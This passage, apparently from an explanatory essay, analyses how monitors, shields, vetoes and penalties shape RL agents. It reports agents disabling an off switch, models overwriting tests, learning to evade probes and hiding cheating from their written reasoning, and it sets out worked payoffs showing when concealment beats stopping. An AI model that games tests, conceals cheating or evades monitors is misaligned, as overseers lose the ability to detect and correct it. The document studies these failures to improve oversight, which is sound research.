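Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In a second world, where a supervisor could halt the agent, evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa learned to disable the off switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank because they ignored the whisky's interference with their moves, just as they ignored a supervisor's override. The other two abstained. The designer can change this for Q-learning by having it record the action it chose before the whisky interfered, so that the randomness counts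 as part of how the world works.

### Which action goes in the log?

The same choice arises on the server. Suppose deleting the archive earns 10, the retention trick earns 9, compressing logs earns 6, and stopping to ask earns 2. The monitor catches 90% of deletions and makes the agent stop and ask instead. It never catches the retention trick. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Average reward if the log holds the executed action | Average reward if the log holds the proposed action |
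|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 10 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Set retention to zero | 9 | 9 |
| Compress logs | 6 | 6 |
| Stop and ask | 2 | 2 |

If the log records executed actions, it includes only the deletions that were not blocked, all of which earned 10. The learner therefore rates deletion highest and keeps proposing it. If the log records proposed actions, the learner rates deletion poorly and switches to the retention trick, or to compressing logs if the trick is unavailable. The learner doesn't learn to leave the archive alone from either log, because the reward doesn't reflect the archive's value to the other teams.

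Silent resampling exerts even less pressure, because another draw from the same policy replaces the deletion. If the monitor catches every deletion, the average reward is the sum of P(a) × R(a)/Z over the allowed actions. That sum stays the same when the deletion becomes more or less likely, provided the allowed actions stay in proportion. Optimising only total reward therefore creates no pressure to propose the deletion more or less often. If the monitor misses a few deletions, each missed one earns a reward of 10, which creates pressure to propose more. A penalty for each redraw would discourage proposing deletions, but it would also reward finding actions that the monitor doesn't recognise.

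### Interruptions, shields and a grammar in the training loop

The idea that an agent should learn as if nobody had interrupted it goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. According to Langlois and Everitt, the paper shows that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa, "Safe Sarsa", ignore interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one, while ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt extend the Q-learning result to any modification that depends on the policy.

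This property is desirable partly because supervision may end. If a safety driver keeps a car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, the car mustn't learn to rely on being corrected.

Engineers often train agents behind a shield, which is software that blocks unsafe actions, or use action masking, which removes those actions from the agent's options. The theory predicts that a learner that ignored the shield may start taking the blocked actions once the shield is removed, because its policy suits a world without one. A learner that never got to try an action has only its initial guess about that action. The agent may also learn to get around the shield while it is still on. Langlois and Everitt cite 2018 work by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

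*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) applied a grammar constraint while training Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their output had to fit the grammar, for example as a JSON list of entities with names from a fixed vocabulary. For each input, the software sampled a group of answers under a mask that enforced the grammar, then added the best answer from a wider search. A frozen copy of the original model scored each answer on how likely it was given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training favoured answers that scored above the rest of their group.

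The mask applied only to sampling. The researchers computed the scores and training updates from the model's unmasked probabilities, because rescaling can make an answer look likely even when the model reached it through tokens it had given low probability. The trained model scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained model choosing the most likely allowed token at each step. Training can evidently teach a model to avoid some of the dead ends that masking creates during generation. But the mask stayed on during testing, so the gain is little evidence of whether the model would keep to the grammar without it.

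Training on either of the two scores alone could leave the model worse than before. Scoring only likelihood tends to favour generic answers that all fit the grammar but lose information from the input. This problem is harder for agents, because a grammar check is always right about what fits, while a monitor can make mistakes.

### Discard it, penalise it or train on the replacement

Developers now often train language models by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Training raises or lowers each attempt's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a coding model makes four attempts. One passes the tests honestly and earns 3, one fails honestly and earns 0, and two cheat by overwriting the tests and earn 3 each. The monitor catches one of the cheating attempts.

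| What the developer does with the caught cheat | Honest solution | Honest failure | Caught cheat | Missed cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.75 | −2.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Takes 3 off its reward | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Discards it | +1 | −2 | no push | +1 |
| Replaces it with a fresh attempt, which happens to be an honest solution | +0.75 | −2.25 | no push | +0.75 |

Only the penalty pushes the caught cheat down. In this example, it also gives the missed cheat its strongest push up. Replacement amounts to discarding the cheat and drawing again, and the new attempt gets its own push of +0.75. In every row, the missed cheat gets the same push as the honest solution.

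When an agent takes many steps, replacing a vetoed action can also reward the earlier steps that prepared for it. If the monitor vetoes the deletion of an archive and the agent goes on to finish the task from the replacement turn, the deletion gets no credit. But the final reward usually counts towards every turn in the run, including those in which the agent paused the archive's backups to prepare for the deletion.

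A developer might also skip the comparison and train the model to imitate whatever passed the monitor. In the earlier example with a careful plan and a shortcut, resampling whole turns reduced the shortcut's share of accepted actions from 20% to 2.6%. A model that learned to imitate those actions perfectly would take the shortcut 2.6% of the time without a monitor. If the monitor's mistakes are random, a second round reduces the share to about 0.3%. But if the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same action, the only shortcuts left are ones it misses, so everything the new model does already passes and further rounds change nothing.

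Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide evidence that this difference matters in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. The real monitors were either probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations, or other language models acting as judges. With an ordinary penalty for flagged attempts, most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

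Discarding flagged attempts, rather than penalising them, helped when the monitor was a probe but not when it was a judge. Penalties shifted the model's activations so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Discarding prevented this entirely, though the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. Even a filter that caught every cheat might not be enough, because all of a model's behaviours share the same weights, so training on the remaining attempts could in principle make cheating more likely.

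Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also taught the model to evade detection more often. With the heaviest penalty, which scaled with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Easier problems helped, since a model that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain from the loophole. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

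How a penalty is applied may also matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares penalties applied through the reward with penalties built into the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises. After training with reward penalties, the monitors still flagged nearly all the examples of cheating that the researchers supplied. After training with loss penalties, they flagged nothing, so a lack of flags was not evidence that the model was honest. Wong and colleagues are less optimistic about reward penalties, which in their experiments were enough to shift the model's activations away from the probe.

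### When hiding pays better than stopping

A penalty removes the reward for getting caught, which is slightly different from removing the reward for cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when that difference leads a model to conceal its cheating. Suppose a task has no honest solution and giving up earns 0. Cheating earns 1, at a cost of 0.05, and hiding the cheat costs another 0.10. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 50% of concealed cheating, and a caught cheat loses its reward. The average payoffs are then

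open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05

concealed cheating: 1 − 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.35

Training favours concealed cheating in this example. In general, concealed cheating beats open cheating whenever the difference between their detection rates exceeds the reward lost by hiding. Giving up would become the best choice here only if the monitor caught more than 85% of concealed cheating. Meanwhile, the developer sees fewer flags and may think the penalty has worked.

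When a model is confident it can solve a task, honest work can earn more reward than concealment, and then the penalty works as intended. Problems arise mostly on tasks that are or seem impossible. A veto creates such a task when it blocks the only honest solution.

Hochberg compares two remedies. The first is to repair the flaw that cheating exploits, which removes the reward whether or not the monitor notices. In the example, concealed cheating then earns −0.15. The second is to reward the model for reporting that a task can't be solved, and check some of the reports. In the example, a true report would have to earn more than 0.35. This resembles giving an agent a way to stop, but adds a reward for using it. Hochberg says OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

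The calculation assumes that the model can already cheat openly or in secret and that each option has known disadvantages, so its thresholds are only illustrative. It also applies only when detections are used in training. Hochberg notes that an output filter that leaves the weights unchanged does not by itself select for any behaviour in the model, and the same is true of a silent veto that nobody trains on.

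Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, draws a broader conclusion from a similar set-up, in which an agent is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking the rules earns more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what their writers want. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a workaround and coherent adaptation. An agent could also learn to respect the rules only in situations that look like safety training.

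Baum applies this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Hochberg is more cautious, and says the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor had selected for the concealment seen there. In theory, such training gives models a clear incentive to conceal their behaviour, but one incident can't show that the incentive had this effect.

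### Penalties on written reasoning

A penalty meant for actions can also penalise the reasoning that precedes them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

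If cheating rose in step with those features, silent cheats roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed cheats fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a more complete version of this in 2025, in *CoT Monitoring*. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. They concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept somewhat worse performance. The effect was milder in the Google run, where the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheats at the end, but the pressure on its reasoning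 was accidental.

A model's reasoning may not stay honest even if the penalty isn't applied to it. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jacob Drori and others in which supervising only a model's outputs could still make its reasoning less revealing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some open models learned to cheat while their written reasoning claimed to be solving the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour and doesn't specifically target cheating. Perhaps the original model's reasoning sounded honest, and the penalty preserved how it sounded while the reward changed the code.

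Silent vetoes could have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose a monitor reads the server agent's reasoning and discards every turn that mentions deleting the archive. The remaining turns include some in which the agent tried to delete the archive without saying so. Training the next model on these turns would teach it not to mention deleting the archive in its reasoning, whether or not it tries to do so.

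According to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps training on samples that its misalignment monitors flag, with their rewards unchanged, because removing them or changing their rewards could select for concealment. This keeps the monitors useful for measuring how often a model misbehaves. However, training also continues to reinforce any flagged cheat that earned a reward until someone fixes the task or the grader.
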